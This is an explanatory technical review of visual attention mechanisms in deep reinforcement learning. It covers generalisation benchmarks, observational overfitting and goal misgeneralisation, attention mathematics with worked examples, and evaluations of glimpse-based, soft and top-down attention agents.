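# Visual attention in deep reinforcement learning and generalisation to unseen observations

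## Acting from images and meeting new ones

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make decisions by trial and error. The network acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights so that actions leading to high rewards become more likely. Its input is often a picture, such as a game screen or the view from a robot's camera, and most of the picture is usually irrelevant to the next action. In this field, visual attention means any mechanism that uses some parts of the picture to make the decision and weakens or drops the rest.

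Researchers study visual attention partly because agents that play at expert level can still fail badly when the background is repainted. They hope that an agent whose decisions depend only on the few parts of the image that matter would be unaffected by such a change. Tests of this idea need to specify what is new, because a new background, a new maze and a new camera angle pose quite different problems.

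### How an agent learns from pictures

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which is an image or a short stack of recent images (one frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving). The policy, a function from observations to actions, picks an action. The environment then produces a reward and the next observation. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and training aims for a policy with a high average return. Most algorithms also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, with γ just below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

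Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. A value function estimates the return that the agent can still expect from its present situation, so the algorithm can judge an action against that estimate without waiting for the episode to end. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) explains that actor-critic methods train two networks together, the policy (the actor) and the value function (the critic). Two common actor-critic algorithms are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). PPO learns from freshly collected experience and limits how far each update can move the policy. SAC reuses stored experience and adds a bonus for keeping the actions varied.

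A convolutional encoder turns the pixels into features for the policy. Its first layer slides small grids of weights, often 3 pixels by 3, across the image. At every position it multiplies the weights by the pixels and adds up the products, so the result is large where the local pattern matches the grid. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones. The encoder outputs a coarser grid of feature vectors, each summarising one region of the image, and the policy computes its action from them. In plain end-to-end training, the encoder learns only from reward, so the policy can come to rely on features that correlate with reward in the training images but not elsewhere. This is called observational overfitting.

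### What counts as new

Zero-shot generalisation is performance in new conditions with no further training. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe each condition by a "context", meaning a random seed or a list of settings that determines the level, the colours and so on, and that stays fixed within an episode. An agent trains on one set of contexts and faces another set at test time. The generalisation gap of a policy π is then

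gap(π) = average return on training contexts − average return on test contexts

The generalisation gap can mislead when used alone. A policy that presses buttons at random scores equally badly everywhere, so its gap is about zero. An agent that falls from 900 to 500 has a gap of 400, and one that falls from 450 to 440 has a gap of 10, but the first still performs better in the new conditions. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods by test return first and using the gap as a secondary measure.

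Conditions can change in at least four ways. A change of appearance alters colours, textures or backgrounds but leaves every object where it was. A change of layout moves the objects or walls, so the right action may change too. A change of camera view leaves the scene unchanged but shifts almost every pixel, including those relevant to the task. A change to the rules alters how the environment responds to actions or what earns reward. Discarding the background clearly helps an agent cope with a new background, but it is much less clear that it helps with a tilted camera, and it cannot by itself teach the agent a new maze.

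The main rival remedy works on the training images. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the observations, so that the network meets more variety than the environment supplies. Random cropping shifts the picture by a few pixels. Random overlay, which Hansen and Wang (2020) introduced in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, blends each observation o with an unrelated photograph ε:

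o′ = (1 − α)o + αε

With α = 0.5, their setting, blending a pixel of brightness 200 with a photograph pixel of brightness 40 gives 120. The correct action stays the same, so training encourages the network to ignore the photograph. Mild alterations such as cropping mostly speed up learning, while strong ones such as overlay improve generalisation more but can slow or destabilise training.

### Four test beds

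Most of the experiments on selective attention use one of four families of tests, and the families differ in what they change.

| Test bed | Appearance | Layout | Camera | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl Generalization Benchmark | yes | no | no | no |
| Distracting Control Suite | yes | no | yes | no |
| Procgen | yes | yes | no | no |
| Altered Atari games | yes | yes | no | yes |

The first two build on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physics tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk or swinging a pole upright, with a maximum return of 1,000. In the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, from the same paper by Hansen and Wang, the agent trains in one fixed scene. Two of the four tests randomise the colours of the background, floor and body, one mildly and the other strongly. The other two use natural videos, which replace only the skybox (the distant backdrop)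 in "video easy" and the whole background in "video hard".

Scores suggest that the video easy and video hard tests differ in more than difficulty, so a good result on video easy is weak evidence about video hard. On the walking task, SAC with random cropping averaged 606 on video easy and 56 on video hard. Hansen and Wang suspect observational overfitting, and found that their baseline agents tended to rely on cues such as shadows, which may be absent at test time. Video hard may therefore remove cues the agent was using as well as add clutter.

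*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) varies object colours, background videos and camera position, each on a scale of severity, without changing the physics. The distractions either stay fixed for an episode or change smoothly from frame to frame. In one experiment, agents trained on clean images and were then tested with each distraction. Backgrounds lowered their scores by far the most. The best agents lost half their score with a colour setting of 0.6 out of 1, a camera setting of 0.2, or a new background blended in at less than a tenth of full strength.

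The suite's standard levels combine all three distractions. "Easy" sets colour and camera to 0.1 and uses four videos; "medium" sets them to 0.2 and uses eight. At 0.1 the camera swings by at most 9 degrees. SAC with random cropping averaged 836 on clean images and 182 on the easy level with still distractions. On the standard levels, agents train and are tested with the distractions on, so the scores measure learning with distractions rather than zero-shot generalisation. The two are easy to confuse when comparing papers.

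*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) presents Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels a program generates from random seeds. The seed sets the layout, the artwork, and where and when things appear. In the easy version an agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, and in the hard version on 500 levels for 200 million. The test draws levels from the full, practically endless supply, so nearly all are unseen. PPO agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Since one seed changes everything at once, one can't tell from a low Procgen score whether the agent failed because of new artwork or a new layout. Kirk and colleagues criticise purely seed-driven benchmarks in general for this.

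The altered Atari games come from *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), which overwrites the console's memory while a game runs because the games' source code is proprietary. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and writing zero into them turns every car black. With this change, the scores of PPO agents trained on the original game fell from 31.4 to 24.6. In Pong, *HackAtari* freezes the opponent's paddle after each of its returns, which ought to make the game easier. Scores fell from 16.0 to −12.6, on a scale from −21 to 21, even though nothing on the screen looked new. The agents had been tracking the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

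Some of the drops are weak evidence about transfer. In Donkey Kong without barrels, PPO fell from 3,480 to 0, but agents trained on the barrel-free version also scored 0. A larger follow-up by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, has more than 224 variations of over 33 games, most of them meant to be no harder than the originals. Every type of agent tested lost score overall. In the same study, 128 people played 15 of the games and one variation of each, and they adapted far better than the agents.

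### Attention, with numbers

An attention layer computes a weighted average, and it computes the weights from the image itself. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the version that is now standard. Every part of the input gets two vectors: a key, which serves for matching, and a value, which carries the content to pass on. A query vector represents what the layer is looking for. The layer takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the key's length dₖ, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The weights are then positive and sum to 1. With many queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

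Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

A Pong screen can be cut into three patches, one each for the ball, the paddle and the scoreboard. If the query is (2, 0, 1, 1), then dₖ = 4 and the divisor is √dₖ = 2.

| Patch | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.705 | (10, 0) |
| Paddle | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.259 | (0, 10) |
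| Scoreboard | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 | (4, 4) |

The output is 0.705 × (10, 0) + 0.259 × (0, 10) + 0.035 × (4, 4), or about (7.19, 2.74). This is mostly the ball's value, with some of the paddle's and a little of the scoreboard's. The scoreboard always contributes something because an exponential is never zero, so its weight can't be either. If its value jumped to (100, 100), the output would move to about (10.57, 6.11) even with the same weights. An unfamiliar picture could also change the weights. If one replaced the scoreboard and the encoder gave it the key (3, 0, 2, 2), its scaled score would be 5 and its weight 0.84. Training has to ensure that unseen distractors get low scores, because the formula doesn't guarantee it.

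Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores in a workable range. If the components of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. Without this scaling, scores for 64 components would typically be around 8 in size, so the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one patch, leaving gradients too small to learn from.

In an agent that acts from images, the patches are usually positions in the encoder's feature grid. *STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) learns a set of query vectors and compares each one with the key at every position. Each query produces a mask, which is a map of weights over the image.

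The attention described so far is soft, meaning that every part contributes something and gradients can train the weights. Hard attention chooses some parts and discards the rest. In the Pong example, keeping only the top patch gives exactly (10, 0), and the scoreboard's value has no effect as long as the ball has the highest score. But the unfamiliar picture, with a scaled score of 5, would outrank the ball, with 3, and hard attention would then keep the picture and drop the ball. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the gradient through the choice is zero. Hard selectors therefore need another training method, such as random sampling or evolutionary search.

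### Saliency maps and two senses of "salient"

Attention weights are part of the agent's computation, whereas a saliency map is an estimate made afterwards, which also works for networks with no attention layer. To make a gradient saliency map, researchers run an observation through the network and pick one output number, such as the policy's score for "move up". They then use backpropagation, which normally computes how each weight affects the training error, to compute how each pixel affects that score. If raising a pixel by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.03, the gradient there is 3. Taking the largest absolute gradient across the three colour channels gives one number per pixel, which a heat map can display. The map describes the effects of small changes to a single image, and researchers disagree about how much it reveals about what an agent relies on.

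The word "salient" is confusing because it has two meanings. In the older one, a thing is salient if it stands out. *Attention, Please! A Survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (de Santana Correia and Colombini, 2021) reviews early computer models of vision. Without reference to a task, these models computed contrasts in features such as brightness, colour and orientation, added them up into a map, and sent the most conspicuous region on for further processing. Later models added top-down cues, for instance by learning a target's features from a training image in which a mask marked the target.

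In the other sense, something is salient if the task needs it, which is less ambiguously called "task-relevant". Echchahed and Castro give the example of a self-driving car, for which the colour of the buildings is irrelevant and the state of the traffic lights is essential. A distant brake light may matter a great deal to the driving even though it stands out far less than a flashing billboard, which doesn't matter. Relevance also depends on the goal, so the colour of the buildings may be relevant if the goal is to find an address. A gradient saliency map shows which pixels one trained network's output responds to, which is different from both kinds of salience, and those pixels may well be the billboard's.

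## The case for using only part of the image

Selective attention rests on the hypothesis that most decisions depend on only a few features of the input, and that relying on the rest is a liability once the images change. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, write that the important information in many image-based tasks is "spatially scarce and very localized". In a platform game, most pixels have nothing to do with the objective. They expect the same to be true in driving games, shooting games and tasks where robots handle objects.

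The features that matter can change from moment to moment. *Attention from Action, for Action* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in robot arms that learn by imitation, copying demonstrated actions instead of learning from reward. The part of the image such a robot needs depends on the robot's position, the stage of the task and the camera view. It may show an object, the place where a tool touches an object, or the spatial relation between two objects. A single crop chosen for the whole task could easily cut out something the robot needs later.

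If the background influences the action, this may not hurt performance during training, because the rest of the network has adapted to the training backgrounds. A new background then changes the action in a way that training could not have corrected.

### Sparse-dependent policies

Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, give the hypothesis a formal version. They call a policy π sparse-dependent if

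π(sₜ) = π(φ(sₜ)), where φ(sₜ) ⊂ sₜ

Here sₜ is the set of state variables at time t (for an image, these could be patches), and φ picks out a small subset of them, which may differ from state to state. A task has a sparse-dependent policy if the agent usually needs far fewer variables than the state contains. Horsch and colleagues set no numerical threshold, so sparsity is a matter of degree.

In a platform game where the agent has to collect a coin at the far right, two screens can look very different even though the correct action in both is to move right. The agent can work this out from the area around itself, the space to its right and the location of the coin. With everything else removed, the two screens are almost identical, so a policy that has learned the correct action on one should also choose it on the other.

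Mazes are at the dense end of the spectrum, because a wall on the far side can determine whether the agent should turn left now. Reactive games, where the agent only has to look at its immediate surroundings, are at the sparse end.

A similar idea appeared well before agents learned from raw pixels. In *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, Jong and Stone (2005) call a variable "policy irrelevant" in a given state if, with the other variables held fixed, one action is optimal whatever value that variable takes. In their taxi example, the passenger's destination is irrelevant while the taxi is on its way to the pick-up point, but matters almost everywhere on the map once the passenger is inside.

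But Jong and Stone also found that the variables an agent needs for acting may not be enough for learning. In their example, one action gives a larger immediate reward than the alternative but leads to a worse state. The two resulting states differ only in a variable that doesn't affect the best action in either. An agent that can't see this variable can't tell the two states apart, so it takes the larger immediate reward and ends up worse off. For an actor-critic agent, this suggests that the critic may need parts of the image that the actor doesn't.

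### Overfitting to a scoreboard

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "observational overfitting". Its opening example uses agents trained on 47 levels of the game Sonic the Hedgehog, with rewards for horizontal progress, and then tested on 11 new ones. Saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures. All of these correlate with progress, because the timer advances and the scenery slides backwards as the character moves forwards.

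Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points. They also trained agents on the normal screen with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. Average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for NatureCNN, a small convolutional network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA, a deeper one. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

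The scoreboard-only agent shows that the shortcut was available, but not how much an agent that sees the whole screen relies on it. The black rectangle is better evidence of that reliance, and its effect was modest, at 8% and 11%. Clouds and textures could still mislead the agent, and a fixed rectangle can't cover things that move.

To study the problem in general, Song and colleagues split each observation into two parts:

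observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

The state s contains information about the game, such as where everything is, and θ identifies the level. The function f draws what looks the same in every level, such as the character, enemies and items. The function g_θ draws what is specific to the level, such as the backdrop, and h combines the two into one image.

The backdrop depends on s, so it gives information about the character's position. In a level the agent has trained on, a policy can earn reward by using this information. In a new level, the same information appears in a different form, and the policy infers the wrong position from it.

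A policy that ignores g has no generalisation gap from this source. Changing θ does not affect the game's dynamics, so the policy takes the same actions, passes through the same states and collects the same average reward in every level. Its average reward over the training levels therefore equals its average over all levels. That reward could still be low, and a change of layout or rules could still create a gap.

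What if a policy ignores g only approximately? Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound for agents that train on clean images and meet distractors at test time. If the physics and the starting states stay the same, it reduces to

gap ≤ L_r · L_π · ϱ · (1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / (1 − γ)

The key quantity is ϱ, the furthest a distractor can move the encoder's features. L_π limits how much the action can change per unit of change in the features, and L_r limits how much the reward can change per unit of change in the action. The last factor is the sum of the discounts γ^t from step 0 to T, which is close to 100 for γ = 0.99 and a long episode. In that case, if L_π and L_r are both 1 and ϱ is 0.01, the gap is at most about 1.

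The derivation compares actions along one fixed sequence of states, so it ignores that an early mistake can lead to states where later mistakes lose more reward. This makes the bound too optimistic for small positive ϱ, but not at ϱ = 0, where the actions are identical. A mask that removes the distractor would make ϱ zero, but so would an encoder that has learned from varied images to give the same features with or without the distractor. A useless encoder that outputs the same features for every image would also have ϱ = 0.

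### An example with one number

In a one-dimensional version of a control problem that Song and colleagues analyse, a cart is s centimetres from its target. The policy chooses a displacement u, and the cart moves to s + u. The observation consists of two readings, o₁ = s and o₂ = c·s. The first reading corresponds to f and the second to g, with c as the level. In training, c is always 1.

Consider all policies of the form

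u = −k(α·o₁ + (1 − α)·o₂)

where k is the strength that the task calls for (here k = 1, which brings the cart home in one step). Since both readings equal s in training, u = −ks for every α. All these policies earn exactly the same reward, so reward alone can't tell them apart. In a new level with c = −1, the control becomes −k(2α − 1)s, and the policies differ widely. For a cart that starts at s = 10:

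| α | Control in training (c = 1) | Control in new level (c = −1) | Final position in new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −10 | −5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | −10 | +10 | 20 |

Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero ends at α = 1/2, because the two readings are identical in every training example and so both weights receive identical updates. This is also the minimum-norm solution, because α² + (1 − α)² is smallest at 1/2. With c = −1, the two halves cancel and the cart doesn't move. If the weights start out unequal, the identical updates leave the difference between them unchanged.

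One remedy is to mask o₂ by setting it to zero in both training and testing. The policy can then use only o₁ and must learn to give it the full weight, so α = 1. The mask is needed during training because, if o₂ is masked only at test time, a policy with α = 1/2 loses half its control and leaves the cart at 5.

Another remedy is to train on both values of c. The control is right for c = 1 whatever α is, but it is right for c = −1 only if 2α − 1 = 1, so again α = 1. The weight on o₂ is then zero, so training on varied data gives the same policy as masking o₂.

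Masking requires knowing which reading is misleading. Masking o₁ by mistake gives α = 0, which makes no errors in training but sends the cart to 20 in the new level. Training on varied data doesn't require this knowledge, but someone has to find or make examples with a different c. A few may be enough. If 2% of the training examples have c = −1, α = 1 is still the only value that gives zero error, although gradient descent corrects the split between the two weights about 50 times more slowly than it corrects their sum.

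Two values of c suffice here because the misleading part is a single number. Song and colleagues analyse a one-step case in which the irrelevant part of the observation has many dimensions and each level encodes the state along new dimensions. After training on m levels, the minimum-norm policy puts a weight of m/(m + 1) on the invariant part. That is 1/2 for one level, as in the example, about 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. In this setting, training on more levels reduces the dependence on g but never fully removes it, whereas a correct mask removes it at once.

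The value 1/2 should not be generalised too far. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied linear control over several steps, where many controllers fit the training data equally well. They proved that in this setting, unlike in ordinary linear regression, gradient descent on the cost does not in general find the minimum-norm controller. How well the learned controller handles new starting states depends on how much of the state space the system passes through during training. The example would still give equal weights over several steps because its two readings are identical in training, but features of real images are rarely identical.

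Architecture also affects overfitting. Song and colleagues found that adding linear layers to a linear policy narrowed the generalisation gap, even though the extra layers can't express any new policy. They also gave convolutional networks only the output of g, so the networks could do well only by memorising each level. On a linear control task, NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA couldn't memorise even 2. The larger version generalised best of the three in CoinRun, the Procgen game about collecting a coin. Some encoders are apparently less prone to this kind of overfitting even without a selector.

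An attention layer does not guarantee, however, that a network will use only part of the image. Song and colleagues trained a network that applied attention directly to the pixels of shrunken CoinRun screens. After training on 100 levels, it scored 9.0 out of 10 on those levels and 2.5 on new ones, while the large IMPALA network with batch normalisation scored 10.0 and 5.5.

### What has to be true

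Selecting part of an image can help an agent generalise to new images only if its decisions depend on few features and the selector finds those features both in training and in images it has never seen.

How much of the image an agent needs to make a decision varies by task, as the contrast between mazes and reactive games shows. If the agent needs most of the image, a strict selector will throw away something important. Selecting part of the image also doesn't help when the change affects the part that the selector keeps. For example, some tests in the DMControl Generalization Benchmark recolour the simulated robot's body, and a mask that perfectly isolates the body still passes the new colour to the policy.

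**The selector finds the right features.** This is hard because a wrong feature can be just as small and localised as the right one. For example, the opponent's paddle misled the Pong agents. Blüml and colleagues explain that the game moves this paddle up and down after the ball, so its height is nearly a copy of the ball's. A policy that looked only at the paddle would be very sparse but would still rely on the wrong feature.

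*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed the same problem in CoinRun. Agents were trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested with the coin in random places. They still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. A preference for fewer features wouldn't have helped, because running right requires less of the image than finding the coin. In the coin example of Horsch and colleagues, if the coin were always at the far right, a selector could drop the coin's patch without doing worse in training.

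Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Both colour and shape had identified the goal in training, and the reward favoured neither.

Varied data can resolve such ambiguities. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their agents by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. More variation is sometimes needed. When Langosco and colleagues varied the position of cheese within a region in one corner of a maze, the agent kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large.

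A learned selector can also use this kind of variation. *TransMASK* (2026), an imitation learning method, assumes that an expert's actions depend only on the relevant parts of the state. Irrelevant variables may correlate with those actions, but when one changes and the expert's action doesn't, the learner has evidence that it can mask that variable. If the demonstrations contain no such variation, the knowledge of what to mask has to come from elsewhere. In Sonic it came from people, who could see that the scoreboard doesn't affect how to jump. Masks and varied data are therefore less independent than the cart example might suggest.

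The case for using only part of the image assumes that the selector still works on new images. Horsch and colleagues point out that the selector is itself a function of the image and can overfit. A typical masked policy computes π(M(s) ⊙ s), where s is the image, the network M produces a mask, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. Because M computes the mask from the whole image, the policy's output can depend on the backdrop even if the mask removes it throughout training. Horsch and colleagues therefore make the computation of the mask sparse as well.

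Suppose M has learned to keep whatever moves. This works very well on an ordinary Pong screen, where it keeps the ball and the two paddles and removes almost everything else. But if a video replaces the black background, everything moves, and M passes the whole image to the policy.

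## Attention layers inside the network

A selector can be part of the agent's network and learn from the same reward as the policy, so nobody has to label which parts of the image matter. Researchers developed the main designs between 2014 and 2021, and more recent designs are variations on them. Most of the evidence for these designs comes from agents' scores in the games they trained on, rather than from tests in new conditions.

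### Hard glimpses

*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) describes an agent that never receives the whole image in full detail. At each step it receives a glimpse made of several square patches centred on the same point. Each patch is twice as wide as the one before, and the agent shrinks them all to the size of the smallest, so the centre is sharp and the surroundings are blurred. A recurrent network, which carries a vector called the hidden state from one time step to the next, combines the glimpses. One output layer uses the hidden state to choose an action, and another uses it to choose where to look next.

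The choice of location is a form of hard attention, and Mnih and colleagues trained it with a rule called REINFORCE. The network outputs a mean location μ, and the agent looks at a random point l near it, drawn from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ. Training then moves μ in proportion to

(R − b) · (l − μ) / σ²

where R is the return that followed and b is the return the agent expected. Suppose that σ is 0.2, the agent looked 0.1 to the right of the mean, and it earned 1 when it expected 0.6. The product is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, so the mean moves to the right. If it had earned 0, the product would be −1.5 and the mean would move to the left. This is a noisy way to learn, because a good return gives credit to every glance that came before it, including the useless ones. (AttentionAgent, a later hard selector, uses evolutionary search instead.)

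Mnih and colleagues tested the agent on Catch, a simple game in which a two-pixel paddle has to catch a one-pixel ball on a 24 × 24 screen. The glimpse had three patches, 6, 12 and 24 pixels wide, with the larger two shrunk to 6 × 6, so the agent received 108 numbers instead of 576. It was rewarded only for catching the ball, but the best agent learned to track the ball and caught it about 85% of the time.

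The model was also trained to recognise handwritten digits among fragments of other digits. On 100 × 100 images with eight fragments, its error rate was 10.8%, compared with 16.5% for a small convolutional network. This suggests that glimpses help with clutter, but the training and test images contained the same kind of clutter.

Querido, Sardinha and Melo (2023), in *Learning to Perceive in Deep Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, combined glimpses with PPO. They used separate recurrent networks for the action and the gaze, and trained both with PPO's limited updates instead of REINFORCE. They compared this agent with three others: plain PPO, which sees the full screen in four stacked frames; PPO with a recurrent network, which sees the full screen one frame at a time; and an agent that looks at random places.

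| Game | Plain PPO | Recurrent PPO | Learned glimpses | Random glimpses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.83 | 19.85 | 19.82 | −20.16 |
| Space Invaders | 2,222 | 813 | 544 | 467 |
| CarRacing | 824 | 660 | 641 | 590 |

The glimpse agent matched recurrent PPO in Pong and CarRacing. But recurrent PPO is the weaker of the two full-view agents, and plain PPO did much better than the glimpse agent in Space Invaders and CarRacing. Learning where to look made a large difference only in Pong. In the other two games, random glimpses did nearly as well as learned ones.

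Even in Pong, the agent mostly looked near the centre of the screen rather than following the ball as a person might, and it got the positions of the paddles from the blurred outer patches. The largest patch was as wide as the screen (160 pixels) and covered 76% of the picture. The agent processed 86% fewer pixels than a full-view agent, mainly by lowering the resolution, so a new background would still have been visible to it through the outer patches. Querido and colleagues did not test the agent on altered images.

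Recent work has moved the idea to cameras that physically turn. In *Eye, Robot* (2025), a robot's camera sits on a fast gimbal. The arm learns by imitating demonstrations, while the gaze learns by reinforcement, with a reward based on how well the arm's actions match the demonstrated ones. *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026) extends this to two eyes and finer manipulation, and notes that earlier methods that learned gaze in simulation struggled to transfer to real robots. In *FoAViS* (2026), learned fixations picked out more informative regions than random or hand-designed ones, but learning the gaze and the task together remained difficult.

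### Soft and hard attention compared

Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network*, tried both kinds of attention in the same agent. They started from the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return from each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Their encoder turns a game frame into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors. A small network scores each of the 49 vectors using the vector and the agent's hidden state, and a softmax turns the scores into weights.

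The soft version passes the weighted average of the 49 vectors to a recurrent network. The hard version uses the weights as probabilities to pick one vector at random, and trains this choice with REINFORCE. Its encoder starts from the trained soft model's parameters, and at each step the hard version has a 50% chance of using the weighted average instead of a single vector.

| Game | DQN | Recurrent, no attention | Hard attention | Soft attention |
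|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,284 | 1,421 | 3,005 | 7,263 |
| Gopher | 1,976 | 3,512 | 2,510 | 5,356 |
| Tutankham | 197 | 181 | 128 | 197 |
| Space Invaders | 916 | 571 | 558 | 650 |
| Breakout | 241 | 72 | 20 | 11 |

Soft attention beat hard attention in every game except Breakout, where both were far worse than DQN. In Seaquest, the player's submarine must surface regularly for oxygen, which the hard-attention agent never learned to do. Sorokin and colleagues suspect that REINFORCE got stuck in a local optimum.

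They conclude that their model has "a greater generalization ability" than DQN because it scored higher in some of the games. This report counts these as training scores, though, because each agent played the game it had trained on.

### Queries from the agent's memory

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known soft-attention agent. The agent attends to the screen through four queries, which it computes from its memory before it processes the current frame. This is called top-down attention, whereas in bottom-up attention the image alone determines the attention weights.

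The recurrent encoder turns each frame into a 27 × 20 grid with 128 numbers at each position. The agent splits each set of 128 into a key of 8 numbers and a value of 120.

It then appends the same 64 numbers, called the spatial basis, to both the key and the value at each position. These numbers encode where the position is. They are products of waves at several frequencies, such as

cos(πui/h) · cos(πvj/w)

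for row i and column j of a grid with h rows and w columns, where u and v are the frequencies. Without them, a weighted sum over the grid would lose track of where things were.

Next, a small network turns the hidden state from the previous time step into four queries of 72 numbers each, 8 for content and 64 for location. Each query's dot products with the 540 keys pass through a softmax to give weights, and the weighted sum of the values is that query's answer. The four answers, together with the queries, go into the recurrent network that picks the action. The answers are a tight bottleneck because they contain only 736 numbers, compared with 99,360 in the values.

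A query's content and location parts allow two kinds of search. If the location part is zero, the query finds an object, such as an enemy, by its content, and the spatial numbers in the answer give the object's position. If the content part is zero, the query reads out whatever is at a given place. The agents used both kinds of search. In Space Invaders, for example, attention stayed on points on either side of the player's ship, and the agent dodged when a bullet crossed one of them.

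Mott and colleagues trained separate agents with attention on each of 57 Atari games and compared them with two types of agent without attention, one feedforward and one recurrent. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score, the median score was 407.1% with attention, 284.5% for the feedforward agent and 45.0% for the recurrent one.

The medians favour attention more than the results for individual games do. Attention beat the feedforward agent in 26 games, lost in 26 and tied in five. Some differences were very large. Attention raised the score in Berzerk from 39.8% to 1,844.3%, but lowered it in Chopper Command from 5,885.2% to 12.3%. The recurrent agent is a weak baseline because it failed to learn several easy games. In Pong it reached 2.0%, while each of the others reached 118.1%.

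A more controlled experiment tested whether the top-down queries mattered. In one variant, the queries were learned but stayed the same at every time step. In the other, there were no queries, and the weights depended only on the size of each key. Across seven games, the median was 541.1% for the original agent and about 275% for each variant.

| Game | Top-down queries | Fixed queries | No queries |
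|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pacman | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% |

Top-down queries did clearly better than fixed queries in five games, made no difference in Enduro and did far worse in Seaquest. Mott and colleagues attribute the Seaquest result to the enemies' very regular pattern, which leaves little need for sequential decisions. However, an agent of the same top-down design scored 546.5% on Seaquest in the 57-game comparison, so chance differences between training runs may also have contributed. The advantage in the five games where top-down queries did better is large and consistent enough to take seriously, but it only concerns learning the training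 game.

The only test on new inputs also used Seaquest. Mott and colleagues edited the frames at the start of an episode to add a fish coming from the left, which never happens in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. Because the fish existed only in the picture, the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again.

This shows that the agent had not just memorised a sequence of moves. But the enemy fish and the background were familiar, and only the fish's time and place were new. A convolutional encoder computes much the same features for a fish wherever it appears, so an agent without attention might have reacted in the same way. Mott and colleagues report no comparison with such an agent, and no scores for the test. Echchahed and Castro credit the design with better generalisation to unseen game configurations, but a test with one fish is limited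 evidence for such a broad claim.

A new background, like the unfamiliar picture in the Pong example, could still produce keys that match the query for "enemy", even though the queries come from memory. The softness of the attention seems to be a smaller problem. When Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero, the agents kept between 88% and 116% of their scores in four games, with error margins of 11 to 29 points. The agents therefore used little information from positions with low weights, at least on the screens they knew.

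### Attention between image locations

In self-attention, the queries come from the image too, one from every position in the feature grid. The output is a new grid in which each position has information about the positions related to it. On a 27 × 20 grid, one top-down query produces 540 weights, whereas self-attention produces 540 × 540, or 291,600.

Self-attention serves to relate distant objects, such as a key and the lock it opens, rather than to select among them, and it need not discard anything. It also gives distractors more ways to affect the network, because an unfamiliar object adds a new query vector as well as new key and value vectors.

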